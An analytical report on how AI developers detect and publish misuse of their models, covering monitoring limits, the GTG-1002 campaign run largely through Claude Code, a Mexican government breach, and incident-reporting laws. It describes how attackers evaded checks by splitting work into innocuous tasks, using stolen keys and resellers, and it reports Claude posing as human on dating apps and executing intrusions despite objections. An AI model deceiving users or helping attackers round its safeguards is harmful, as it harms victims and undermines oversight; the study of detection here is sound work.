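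Anthropic uses AI-written summaries to follow activity over weeks. In hierarchical summarization, a model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, so that a person can review what a user has been doing in a few minutes. Clio, another Anthropic tool, groups similar conversations across many users, which makes unusual clusters easier to notice. Summaries can reveal a purpose that no single message contains, but they also leave out details, and the detail that reveals a crime may be a single line in a long file.

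### Investigators and tips

Investigators can compare activity on the service with what happens outside it, which automated tools can't do. In one case, Anthropic's staff connected about 70 news websites that looked like independent local newsrooms on several continents to one user account and a French advertising agency. The sites used the same hosting, and on one day in September 2025 they published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other.

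Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, or about 7,900 a day. At that rate, staff can't find out what most of those users were trying to do. Many of the bans may be routine, for example for using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations in the September report through tips from partners, and found the other seven through its own detection and investigations. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, pointed Anthropic to an operation run through a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI warned Anthropic about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform, which led Anthropic to a Kenyan user producing fake grassroots posts. Tips are valuable because they don't depend on a developer's own monitoring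 having worked, but they only cover cases that somebody else has already noticed.

### GTG-1002

In September 2025, Anthropic's monitoring caught an attack early. A Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, was using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps.

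An automated system alerted Anthropic to the campaign in mid-September, and staff began investigating at once. Over the next ten days they banned accounts as they found them and notified the organisations affected. That December, Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that Anthropic had noticed the campaign within two weeks of the attackers' first confirmed offensive activity. MITRE, a research organisation that catalogues cyberattacks, dates the campaign to September, so it probably began in the first half of the month.

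Checks on single messages were of limited use because the attackers' software divided the work into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. The sustained activity triggered detection instead. At its peak, the operation made several requests a second, far more than a person could type. This speed made Claude useful to the attackers, but it also made them easier to notice. A smaller operation would have left less activity for the monitoring to detect.

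Two weeks is quick for detecting espionage, which often goes unnoticed for months, but a handful of break-ins had already succeeded by then. The attackers also seem to have given other teams access to the victims' networks, and banning Claude accounts would not remove that access. The two weeks are counted from the first offensive activity that Anthropic could confirm, so it may have missed earlier activity.

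Guru and colleagues later compared GTG-1002 with other users among 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. They used ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods, which lists techniques under 14 tactics, or goals, such as getting into a network or stealing data. GTG-1002 had used 30 techniques across 13 tactics and scored 100, the maximum, on Anthropic's risk scale. But dozens of users rated medium-risk had used a similar range, and several rated low-risk had used more than 30 techniques.

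The range looked ordinary because the catalogue records which methods an attacker uses and has no entry for how an AI agent chains them together. One hacker may ask Claude for a network-scanning script and, a week later, for help with a stolen password. GTG-1002 had Claude scan the network, find the weakness, use the password and decide what to try next, with hardly any human involvement. The catalogue would record the same two entries for both. A monitoring system that ranked users by how many techniques they used would have put several low-risk users above the most dangerous one. Anthropic says it is now developing signals for this kind of chaining.

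### When the developer keeps no records

A developer needs a record of activity to connect it over two weeks. Zero data retention, which is popular with companies in regulated industries, removes most of that record. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* acknowledges that its existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction individually, while some serious risks may be visible only across several.

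Under these agreements, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and it may store content when needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. It could therefore count flags per account, as in the example above. But investigators may have no text showing what triggered an old flag, and an interaction that raised no flag may leave no record at all. One research platform in the September report's biology cases used a zero-retention service to hide its content.

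Anthropic responded to this problem with a 30-day retention rule for its most capable models, in force since June 9, 2026. The rule changed nothing for people with ordinary Claude subscriptions, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the company argued for storing data "for a meaningful period of time" but did not explain why it chose 30 days. Thirty days would have been enough for GTG-1002 and would be just about enough for a month-long campaign, but it would be too short for a user who returns to a project every few weeks.

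Business customers disliked the rule, and both companies have since looked for ways to detect patterns without having their own staff read the content. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August 2026. The system checks related interactions for signs of misuse and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Customers must provide storage that they control, according to OpenAI's documentation. Anthropic followed on September 1 with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* describes as automated monitoring without human review by Anthropic. The logs stay in the customer's cloud, and the customer's staff handle the alerts.

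Sending alerts to the customer should work well when an outsider is abusing the customer's access, because the customer's staff know what their own software normally does. It is much weaker when the customer is the misuser, because the alerts may then go to the people they are about.

### Misuse under another name

Even a complete record can point to the wrong person, as it does when an attacker uses a stolen API key. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used stolen keys for a month to target 42 organisations, including European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of them. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, some of which showed people's political opinions, and then built a service for searching by name for people connected with the targeted movement.

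Suppose an attacker sends 200 requests a day. On a new account, those requests are all of the traffic. On an account stolen from a company that sends 20,000 a day, they are 1% of it, and the account would look like an ordinary business's in a summary. The developer would have to notice a change in the customer's behavior, but customers' behavior also changes when they launch a product or hire a new team. Even if the developer correctly detects the attack, banning the account cuts off the victim along with the thief. Anthropic eventually found the hacktivist but does not explain in its write-up what revealed the campaign, so the case is little help in judging how many others go unnoticed.

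Resellers make it even harder to tell who is using a model. A reseller buys access to a model and passes on requests from its own customers, so a single account may contain the work of many strangers. One account in the biology cases served more than a dozen unrelated customers. If analysts treat such an account as one person's project, a dangerous customer's requests will be hard to pick out from everyone else's, and the flags they raise will count against all the customers.

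Accounts that Anthropic had linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba also turned out to carry requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, two other Chinese AI developers.

People who use a model through a reseller may not know which model is answering. Over ten days, the Chinese developer Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude from customers who thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. One customer, whom Anthropic believes to be connected with the Chinese military, asked whether a person under video surveillance was behaving abnormally. Anthropic could read that request, but the account details described Moonshot's network of fake accounts, not the customer. If a developer bans a reseller's account, the customer can switch to another service or run a model on a private computer.

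### Work in pieces

Some users divide a project among many sessions so that no single session reveals its purpose. An Iranian user in the September report was building tools to spy on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into smaller tasks. Weapons engineers in Yemen also spread their work over many sessions. The safeguards blocked many of their requests but let others through, and the engineers test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic was eventually able to work out the purpose in both cases because the combined sessions included technical work that made it fairly clear.

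The dating-app network was harder to recognise. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps that advertised real people. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude played over 4,700 invented characters, who exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. About three in four profiles were AI. The rest belonged to paid workers, who appeared on video calls to make the apps look genuine. Users had a message quota and could buy more.

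Claude produced about 2.4 million messages for the studio in those two weeks, and each conversation could have come from an ordinary companion or role-play app, where customers know they are talking to a machine. The studio's standing instructions told the characters never to admit to being automated, which is a clue, but a role-play app might give the same instruction to keep a character believable. The lie was in the advertising and the payments were made inside the apps, so neither was visible in any exchange with Claude. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude mentioned the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character. A monitor that read this reasoning might have flagged some conversations, but only a small number.

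The studio's accounts were easier to detect than its deception. Most belonged to Chinese reseller networks, and Anthropic often shuts down such accounts because of how they operate, regardless of what the messages contain. A developer can therefore stop a fraud without learning that there was one. This protects the victims for a while but gives the developer nothing to compare with the safety evaluation. The studio also used other companies' models to suggest replies to its workers and to edit pictures. Those companies had even less evidence of the fraud until Anthropic shared its findings with them.

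One Russian procurement case involved too little activity to attract attention. The user, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, was looking for goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for the Russian government and defence industry. The goods included German-made magnetometers (instruments that measure magnetic fields), several thousand space-grade solar wafers, and oxygen systems for aircrews. Claude looked up suppliers, drafted price requests and wrote tender documents.

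Anthropic calls this kind of activity particularly hard to identify because each request seems "individually mundane". Legitimate importers send the same kinds of emails, so a classifier strict enough to stop these requests would also block many legitimate ones. The requests were misuse because of where the goods were going, which the emails were written to hide from suppliers. Even after its investigation, Anthropic could not confirm whether the final customers for some of the orders had any link to the Russian state or its arms makers.

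But the manager had also used Claude to write briefings for the bureau's director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. An honest importer might have written nearly everything else in the account.

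## What published threat reports count and what they leave out

Most of what the public knows about cases like the Moscow procurement manager's comes from threat-intelligence reports, in which developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe malicious users they have found and banned. Each company decides which cases to include, and the three don't count the same things, so the reports don't measure how much AI misuse there is, though people often quote them as if they did.

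### Three series of reports

OpenAI has published threat reports since early 2024. In an early one, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, it said it was following the example of other technology companies and wanted to promote information sharing. The February 2026 edition, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes seven cases. Since then, OpenAI has published shorter reports that each cover one or two operations.

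OpenAI mainly counts operations. It bans a "cluster" of accounts that it believes the same people control, gives the operation a name, and often leaves out how many accounts were in the cluster. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), for example, gives no indication of how many accounts were used in the two Chinese operations it covers.

Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025 and again in September 2026. The latest covers seven areas, from hacking and fraud to biological misuse and weapons development. Anthropic counts attackers and gives many of them a number, but one number can cover a lot of people. GTG-50014, for example, refers to several groups of suspected ShinyHunters affiliates. The groups had their own tools and ways of working, but Anthropic judged them to be part of one operation. A researcher building a database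 could enter them as one case or several.

Google's series, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), is named after the Google Threat Intelligence Group and grew out of an analysis published in January 2025. New editions appeared in February, May, September and November 2026. The May edition draws on activity on Google's own model, Gemini, on Google's research, and on the work of Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins for affected organisations. The tracker therefore includes attacks that didn't involve Google's models. In one, criminals planned to exploit a previously unknown software flaw on a large scale. Google is highly confident that they found the flaw with the help of an AI model, and doesn't believe the model was Gemini.

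The September edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also covers both Gemini and other companies' tools. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, lists spies, criminals and influence operators among the attackers, some of whom steal access to paid AI services. In one case, described in SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then built an automated attack system from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. The attacker compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. Mandiant's investigators traced the campaign to someone they suspect was after money.

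Mandiant's cases start with a victim, so Google can learn of attacks that left no trace on its own AI service. But the investigators may not be able to see what the attacker typed into the chatbot. On Gemini, by contrast, Google saw influence operators use the model to help write articles and create other material, but by May it had not found any of that material in circulation.

### How a case gets into a report

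Anthropic picks cases that are notable and novel. OpenAI's reasons vary between reports. It published its June 2026 report on two Chinese operations even though most of their posts got little or no response. One operation complained that data centres were raising Americans' electricity bills, and the other was connected to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI said the operations mattered because Chinese operators were testing messages opposing American AI infrastructure.

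In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a fake think tank called the International Burke Institute. Its audience was also fairly small, but OpenAI found it interesting because it was elaborate. The institute had a list of famous supposed experts and a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked were copied from elsewhere. In October, OpenAI reported on two operations that had reached much larger audiences. A trend drawn through these three reports would mostly reflect OpenAI's reasons for publishing.

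Choosing cases for their novelty can make a method disappear from the reports as it becomes common. In November 2025 Anthropic devoted a whole report to GTG-1002, the Chinese group that had Claude run most of a hacking campaign. By September 2026 it wrote that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the same method. Most of these attackers will probably never get a report of their own, so the number of published cases could fall while the number of attacks rises.

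In the cases they publish, the companies also usually withhold victims' names and say little about which signals led them to an attacker. Both omissions are reasonable, since attackers read these reports too, but leaving out the signals makes it harder to judge how much misuse a company overlooks.

### The 832 banned accounts

The June 2026 study by Guru and colleagues, which compared GTG-1002 with other banned hackers, is the closest thing to statistics in any of the three series. From the accounts Anthropic banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, they selected the 832 with enough detail to match the user's activity to MITRE's catalogue.

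That choice affects the results. An analyst has much less to match when someone asks for one phishing email and leaves than when someone works with Claude for a month. The median account in the study used 16 techniques, and the median for all the hackers Anthropic banned that year was probably lower.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts: how threatening the user is, how much the model contributed to the harm the user wanted, and the actual or potential impact. Security risk formulas often multiply such factors, so a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues added them so that someone who builds working malware but has no known victim would still get a meaningful score. They acknowledge that, as a result, the score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

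The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

Better detection could have produced the whole increase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the same 1,500 people misuse the service in each half of the year, and that 500 of them are medium risk or higher while the rest are lower risk. Anthropic at first catches 20% of both groups. Its detection then improves, and it catches 50% of the medium-or-higher-risk group but still 20% of the lower-risk group.

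| | Low risk | Medium risk or higher | Share medium or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All misusers, in each half | 1,000 | 500 | 33% |
| Caught in the first half | 200 | 100 | 33% |
| Caught in the second half | 200 | 250 | 56% |

Nothing about the misusers has changed, yet the share of risky accounts has risen by about as much as it did in the study.

Better detection can explain the whole rise only if it improved more for riskier accounts than for low-risk ones. If Anthropic had doubled its detection rate for both groups, the share would have stayed at 33%. The number of riskier accounts caught for each low-risk one rose from 0.50 to 1.28, a factor of about 2.5. For detection alone to explain that, Anthropic's chance of catching a riskier account, relative to its chance of catching a low-risk one, must also have grown by a factor of about 2.5. If that relative chance grew by a factor of 1.5,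 and the first half's figure was accurate, the true share rose from 33.5% to about 46%. That would still be a serious change, but only a little over half as large as the published one.

Detection may have improved unevenly during the study. Its midpoint falls in September 2025, the month Anthropic caught GTG-1002. In November the company said it had expanded its detection and built better classifiers in response. Tools designed after a case like that are likely to be better at finding attackers who operate inside a victim's network, and these users score highest. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move between machines within a network averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts.

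Scores could also have risen because investigators learned more about each user. An account may get a low impact score when no victim is known, then a higher one once investigators identify the company its user broke into.

Guru and colleagues point to a change in the attackers' activity between the two halves. Searching for user accounts on a network became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, and both usually mean that the attacker has already got in. Tool-building fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. This shift is consistent with a real increase in risk, but the data come from the same banned accounts, and better detection of break-ins would produce the same pattern.

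Some of the increase is probably real. AI coding agents improved a lot during that year, and 80% of the users in the study misused Claude Code, so attackers probably attempted more with it. Anthropic could narrow down how much of the increase is real by running its newer detectors on any traffic it still has from the first half, to see whether they would have caught more high-risk users. It could also publish separate figures for accounts it found through outside tips, since those figures depend less on its own tools.

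### What one case can prove

A single well-documented case shows that a kind of misuse exists, and often shows in detail how it works. Several cases give a minimum count, provided the company identified them correctly. That minimum applies to one company at a time. OpenAI noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it was increasingly finding attackers who seemed to use several AI models, so adding up the companies' lists would count some operations twice.

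It is much harder to learn from these reports how often misuse succeeds or what the attackers would have done without the model. One example is a romance scam that OpenAI described in February 2026 and named "Date Bait". The scammers, who were very likely in Cambodia, targeted men in Indonesia. They used ChatGPT to write ads for a fake dating service, Klub Romantis, and aimed them at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. Men who clicked on an ad reached an AI chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist and sent them to the messaging app Telegram.

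There, the scammers used human workers and automated messages to gain his trust. A "mentor" then pressed him to complete increasingly expensive "missions", such as buying a VIP card or putting down a hotel deposit. Finally, the scammers invented a large fee, which they called "the kill". Once he had paid as much as he could, they blocked him.

OpenAI could describe the method so precisely because the scammers also used ChatGPT for their office work. They had ChatGPT translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, analyse the accounts, and write daily reports that gave each target an estimated "kill" value. OpenAI's evidence of the scam's impact came mainly from this material, which suggested that the scammers were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI thought they were likely defrauding hundreds of people a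 month, but it could not independently verify what the scammers had written.

"Thousands of dollars a day" could mean $700,000 a year or more than $3 million. The scammers' figures could also be too high or too low. A kill value is what a worker hopes to get, and workers have reason to sound hopeful to a supervisor. But the figures would omit any victims the scammers handled without ChatGPT. Errors can occur even when OpenAI has the original document. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah from a victim, which OpenAI converts to $12,000, although it was worth only about $1,200.

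In another case from the same report, scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money people had lost to earlier scams. This time the FBI and a law firm the scammers had impersonated issued public warnings. The warnings independently confirm that the scam existed, but they don't establish how many people paid.

OpenAI had stronger outside evidence in October 2026, when it announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* that it had banned a Russian group and an Iranian group. The Russian group ran a supposed research centre in Latin America and tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the group mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see the group use the models to create campaign material.

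A report to a superior is as likely to be exaggerated as a scammer's daily figures are, but the Russian group's work left traces that OpenAI could check. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that during protests in Bolivia, the group spread a fake recording in which a water company employee seemed to say that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government publicly denied the claim, which is good evidence, independent of the operators' own reports, that the rumour had spread.

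OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Category 1, the lowest, is for operations that stay on one platform and never reach a wider audience. OpenAI put June's two Chinese operations in category 1, August's fake think tank at the low end of category 3, and October's Russian operation in category 5, the highest rating it had ever given. It put the Iranian group in category 4 because the group placed almost 100 articles, under the names of at least seven invented journalists, in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets.

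These ratings apply to the whole operation, not to AI's part in it. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) notes that much of what the Russian research centre published appeared to be original work by local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. A rating of 5 therefore does not show that ChatGPT gave the operation much uplift. The main effect of using ChatGPT may have been to get the operation caught. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) says that the internal reports provided information about campaigns that had not previously been attributed to Russia.

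Threat reports occasionally give some indication of what would have happened without the model. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The same user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway, although the refusal may have made it slower or clumsier. In a different operation, some posts from a single AI-generated batch received tens of thousands of views and others almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the accounts that posted them probably mattered more than the use of AI.

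Date Bait has no comparison case, so the evidence doesn't show how the scam would have gone without ChatGPT. Romance scams are much older than chatbots, and OpenAI thought targeted advertising was an important reason this one drew people in. Without ChatGPT, the scammers might have hired translators and carried on, or they might have had a tenth as many victims.

Counting successes among published cases wouldn't give a reliable success rate either. An attacker whom a developer bans halfway through an operation achieves less than one who goes unnoticed, so detected cases may make misuse look less successful than it is. But developers prefer to write about striking cases, and successful operations are more striking than failed ones. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

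### Reasons to publish and reasons to stay silent

Anthropic says it publishes because it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services. Publishing can also show customers and governments that a company monitors for misuse, and it can help sell the company's products. *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), in which Google announced its November 2026 tracker, also explains how Google's own product, Google AI Threat Defense, protects against such attacks.

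OpenAI depends on new data centres, and in its June report it chose to publicise a Chinese campaign against them that had almost no audience. The report calls the American debate over data centres legitimate and says there is no sign that the campaign shifted public opinion. A reader could still conclude that people who object to data centres are repeating Chinese propaganda. OpenAI's stake in data centres is a reason not to treat its choice of cases as neutral, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

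Companies also have strong reasons not to publish. A company that publishes a case has to admit that its product helped a criminal, which invites bad press and perhaps lawsuits. Publishing may reveal how the company's monitoring works or interfere with a police investigation. It can also make a company that searches hard for misuse look as if it has a worse problem than one that barely looks.

These pressures are probably greatest in the cases that matter most for safety evaluations. If a model gave someone serious help with a weapon after evaluators had concluded it couldn't, a developer that reported the case would have to admit both the misuse and the evaluation error. There is no evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has hidden a case like this, but a company's published reports would look the same if it had.

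The best defence of selective reports is that they are meant as warnings. OpenAI says it wants to help the industry and the wider public recognise and avoid threats. Choosing cases for their novelty suits that purpose, because a security team learns more from one unfamiliar attack than from the fiftieth ordinary phishing email. Anthropic publishes technical traces of some attackers' tools, which other organisations can search for on their own networks. Google told the software's makers about the flaw that criminals were planning to exploit, and thinks this may have prevented the attack. Doctors similarly publish case reports about one patient's strange reaction to a drug without knowing how many others will have it.

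This is a convincing defence of individual cases, but it doesn't cover the general claims the companies also make about trends or safeguards. Guru and colleagues present the rise from 33% to 56% as their most striking result. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) has the subtitle "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". News coverage then repeats the general claim. For example, Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* that attackers are increasingly using AI to automate and scale up their work. Selected cases can't establish this on their own, though it may well be true.

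The companies could support such claims by publishing how many investigations they opened, how many began with an outside tip, and what fraction ended up in a report. These totals wouldn't expose any victim or detection method. Anthropic already publishes the total number of accounts it bans, which was 1.45 million in the second half of 2025. The 832 accounts in its study are a tiny fraction of that number, and without a breakdown, nobody outside the company can tell how many of the others belonged to hackers.

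### What incident-reporting laws add

Laws can take some of this choice away from developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. Harm counts as catastrophic only if a single incident involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have played a particular part, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

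Probably none of the cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report would qualify. As far as anyone knows, GTG-1002 wouldn't either, because people approved the main steps and the known damage was far below $1 billion. A fraud with thousands of victims can also fall well short of the threshold.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It defines an incident similarly to California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report one. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold for reporting. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These include a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The case of the hacktivist who made people's political opinions searchable by name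 might fall under the last of these. An accompanying voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

These duties mean that an authority should hear about a grave incident even when the developer would rather keep it quiet, but the public may not. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. Independent researchers usually couldn't compare an incident with what the developer's evaluators had concluded, though officials could.

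None of the three laws can make a developer report an incident it doesn't know about. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's 72 hours also depend on what the developer has learned. Under the European code, the reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. If someone uses a model to plan a theft and the police never ask about AI, the reporting period never starts.

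Lawmakers have tried to reduce the problem. California requires large developers to publish how they identify critical incidents, and requires its Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public. The European code calls for companies to look for incidents in police and media reports, on social media and in research papers. These measures help when somebody has already connected a harm to AI, but they do little about misuse that nobody has recognised.

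## Misuse that outsiders discovered first

A case of misuse that outsiders find first can show what the developer's monitoring missed. But developers rarely say what they knew beforehand, and sometimes they had already noticed the user and told nobody.

### The Mexican government breach

In February 2026 Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, announced that a hacker had used Claude to break into Mexican government networks and steal 150 gigabytes of data. According to a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal, the attacks began in December 2025 and lasted about a month. The stolen files included voter records, government employees' credentials, civil registry files and documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the 195 million can't be a count of living taxpayers. Valverde (2026), in *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government*,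 says the records cover both individuals and entities.

Gambit found the breach largely by luck. Its researchers were testing new ways to observe hackers online when they came across publicly accessible evidence of several active or recent attacks. One set of files contained long conversations with Claude about breaking into the Mexican systems.

Gambit published a follow-up technical report on April 10, which extended the campaign's timeline to mid-February. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* gives the main figures. The attackers wrote more than 1,000 prompts, which led to more than 5,000 commands. Claude generated and ran about 75% of the remote hacking activity. The attackers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyze the stolen data. It produced 2,597 reports on data from 305 internal servers, and the attackers gave those reports to Claude.

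Claude objected several times. It asked for evidence that the work was authorised, declined to build some tools, and called instructions to delete logs "red flags", but it still carried out thousands of commands.

An Anthropic representative told Bloomberg that the company had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. That suggests Anthropic learned of the campaign from Gambit, although the representative did not say whether any of Anthropic's systems had flagged the accounts earlier. If they had, nobody acted in time to prevent the thefts. Weeks before the campaign began, Anthropic had announced better detection in response to GTG-1002, the Chinese spying operation.

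The slow pace may have helped the attackers avoid detection. The 1,000 prompts and 5,000 commands over about 50 days average 20 prompts and 100 commands a day, which is light use for a programming agent and far below GTG-1002's peak. But a monitoring system could have counted Claude's refusals, which were a signal regardless of pace.

OpenAI said that it had identified the hacker's attempts to break its rules, that its tools had refused to comply, and that it had banned the accounts. It also thanked Gambit for getting in touch. OpenAI's statement is hard to reconcile with Gambit's account, in which ChatGPT advised the attackers on moving through the networks and GPT-4.1 wrote thousands of reports. Both could be partly right if OpenAI was referring only to the openly malicious requests. Summarising many government documents looks much like office work, and OpenAI's systems may not have recognised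 it as part of a theft.

### What the Mexican authorities said

Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach or unauthorised access in recent months. The federal tax authority also dismissed the report, according to SC Media. The state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems and said only federal networks were affected, which weakens the federal agencies' denials. Several other supposed victims did not immediately comment.

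The government had already said in December that it was investigating breaches at various public institutions, though it isn't clear whether these were the same ones. Valverde reported in March that the anticorruption ministry had opened inquiries into whether the data came from outside hackers or from insiders misusing their credentials. So even after Gambit's announcement, investigators were still considering an explanation that involved no hacker or AI.

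The best support for Gambit's findings comes from Dragos, an industrial security company that Gambit asked to examine the part of the campaign aimed at Monterrey's water utility. Dragos analysed more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI, and concluded in *AI in the Breach* that the attackers had broken into the utility's office network in January 2026. Claude then identified a server that might lead to the equipment controlling water and drainage, and tried many passwords on it. None worked, and Dragos saw no further evidence that the attackers had reached the control systems.

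Dragos's analysis makes it much harder to believe that nothing happened, but it relied on files that Gambit had recovered, so it can't rule out a problem with those files.

Several details are still unsettled. Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* puts the February count of victims at ten government bodies and a financial institution, while the April report counts nine agencies. Accounts also differ on whether there was one attacker or a small group. VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* notes that Gambit held back its full report to give the affected organisations more time to respond, and that Mexico had not confirmed the breach.

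Gambit had a reason to make the breach sound dramatic, since it announced $61 million in funding alongside its findings. Its evidence also came from the attackers' own files, and an AI-written report of a successful break-in may be wrong. But an agency that had failed to notice a theft would honestly say that it had found none. The break-ins very probably happened, but the amount taken from each agency is much less certain. Comparing a sample of the stolen records with the agencies' own databases would resolve most of the uncertainty.

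### Hackers who left their servers open

Amazon found another large campaign in much the same way. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026. These devices control the traffic in and out of an organisation's network. The attacker, probably one person or a small group looking for money, used weak passwords and login pages open to the internet.

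During routine work, Amazon's investigators found a publicly accessible server that held the attacker's tools. The attacker had also left unencrypted files there, including attack plans, source code and victims' firewall settings.

Amazon recognised the use of AI partly from the code, which had comments that merely repeated function names, a simple structure with far more effort spent on formatting than on making it work well, and a tendency to fail in unusual situations. This evidence is suggestive at best, because an inexperienced programmer might write such code without AI. The attacker's plans were stronger evidence, with step-by-step instructions, expected success rates and time estimates. Amazon also found evidence close to proof, an instance in which the attacker had given an AI service the complete layout of a victim's internal network, along with working credentials, and asked how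 to reach more of its computers.

Amazon concluded that the attacker had used at least two commercial AI providers, but it did not name them. It said it shared its findings with "relevant partners", which may or may not have included those providers. One or both may already have banned the attacker weeks earlier. The case shows that outsiders can find AI misuse without a developer's help, but not that a developer's monitoring failed.

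Amazon also doesn't say how many of the firewalls' owners had noticed anything. Many probably hadn't, since an attacker who logs in with the right password looks a lot like an employee.

The DFIR Report, which publishes analyses of break-ins, describes another open server in *Bissa Scanner Exposed*. The server held more than 13,000 files. Its owner had scanned millions of websites and other internet-facing systems for a known flaw and successfully attacked more than 900. Saved transcripts showed the owner using Claude Code to understand, repair and improve the scanning software. The recovered stolen data dated from April 2026, but storage records suggest the operation went back to September 2025. The DFIR Report told the major victims directly. It doesn't say what Anthropic knew about the operation.

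Keys to AI services were the largest category of stolen credentials. Attackers can use these keys to hide their identity, so an operation that one developer missed could make later misuse harder for every developer to detect.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a later campaign against Mexican organisations. The attackers had left a chat program for using AI models open to the internet on one of their servers. They had also made a long series of numbered scripts, each fixing the previous one. Unit 42 considers this consistent with AI use, though a person repeatedly correcting their own mistakes could have produced the same series. Unit 42 argues that as less skilled people take up AI, their carelessness with their own servers will remain the most reliable way to track them, which would mean that outsiders continue to learn mostly about attackers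 who hide poorly.

### Violent crimes

Police who investigate a killing or a bombing routinely search the suspect's phone and computer. This makes them more likely than the owner of a hacked firewall to discover that a chatbot was used, and they can discover it without the developer's help.

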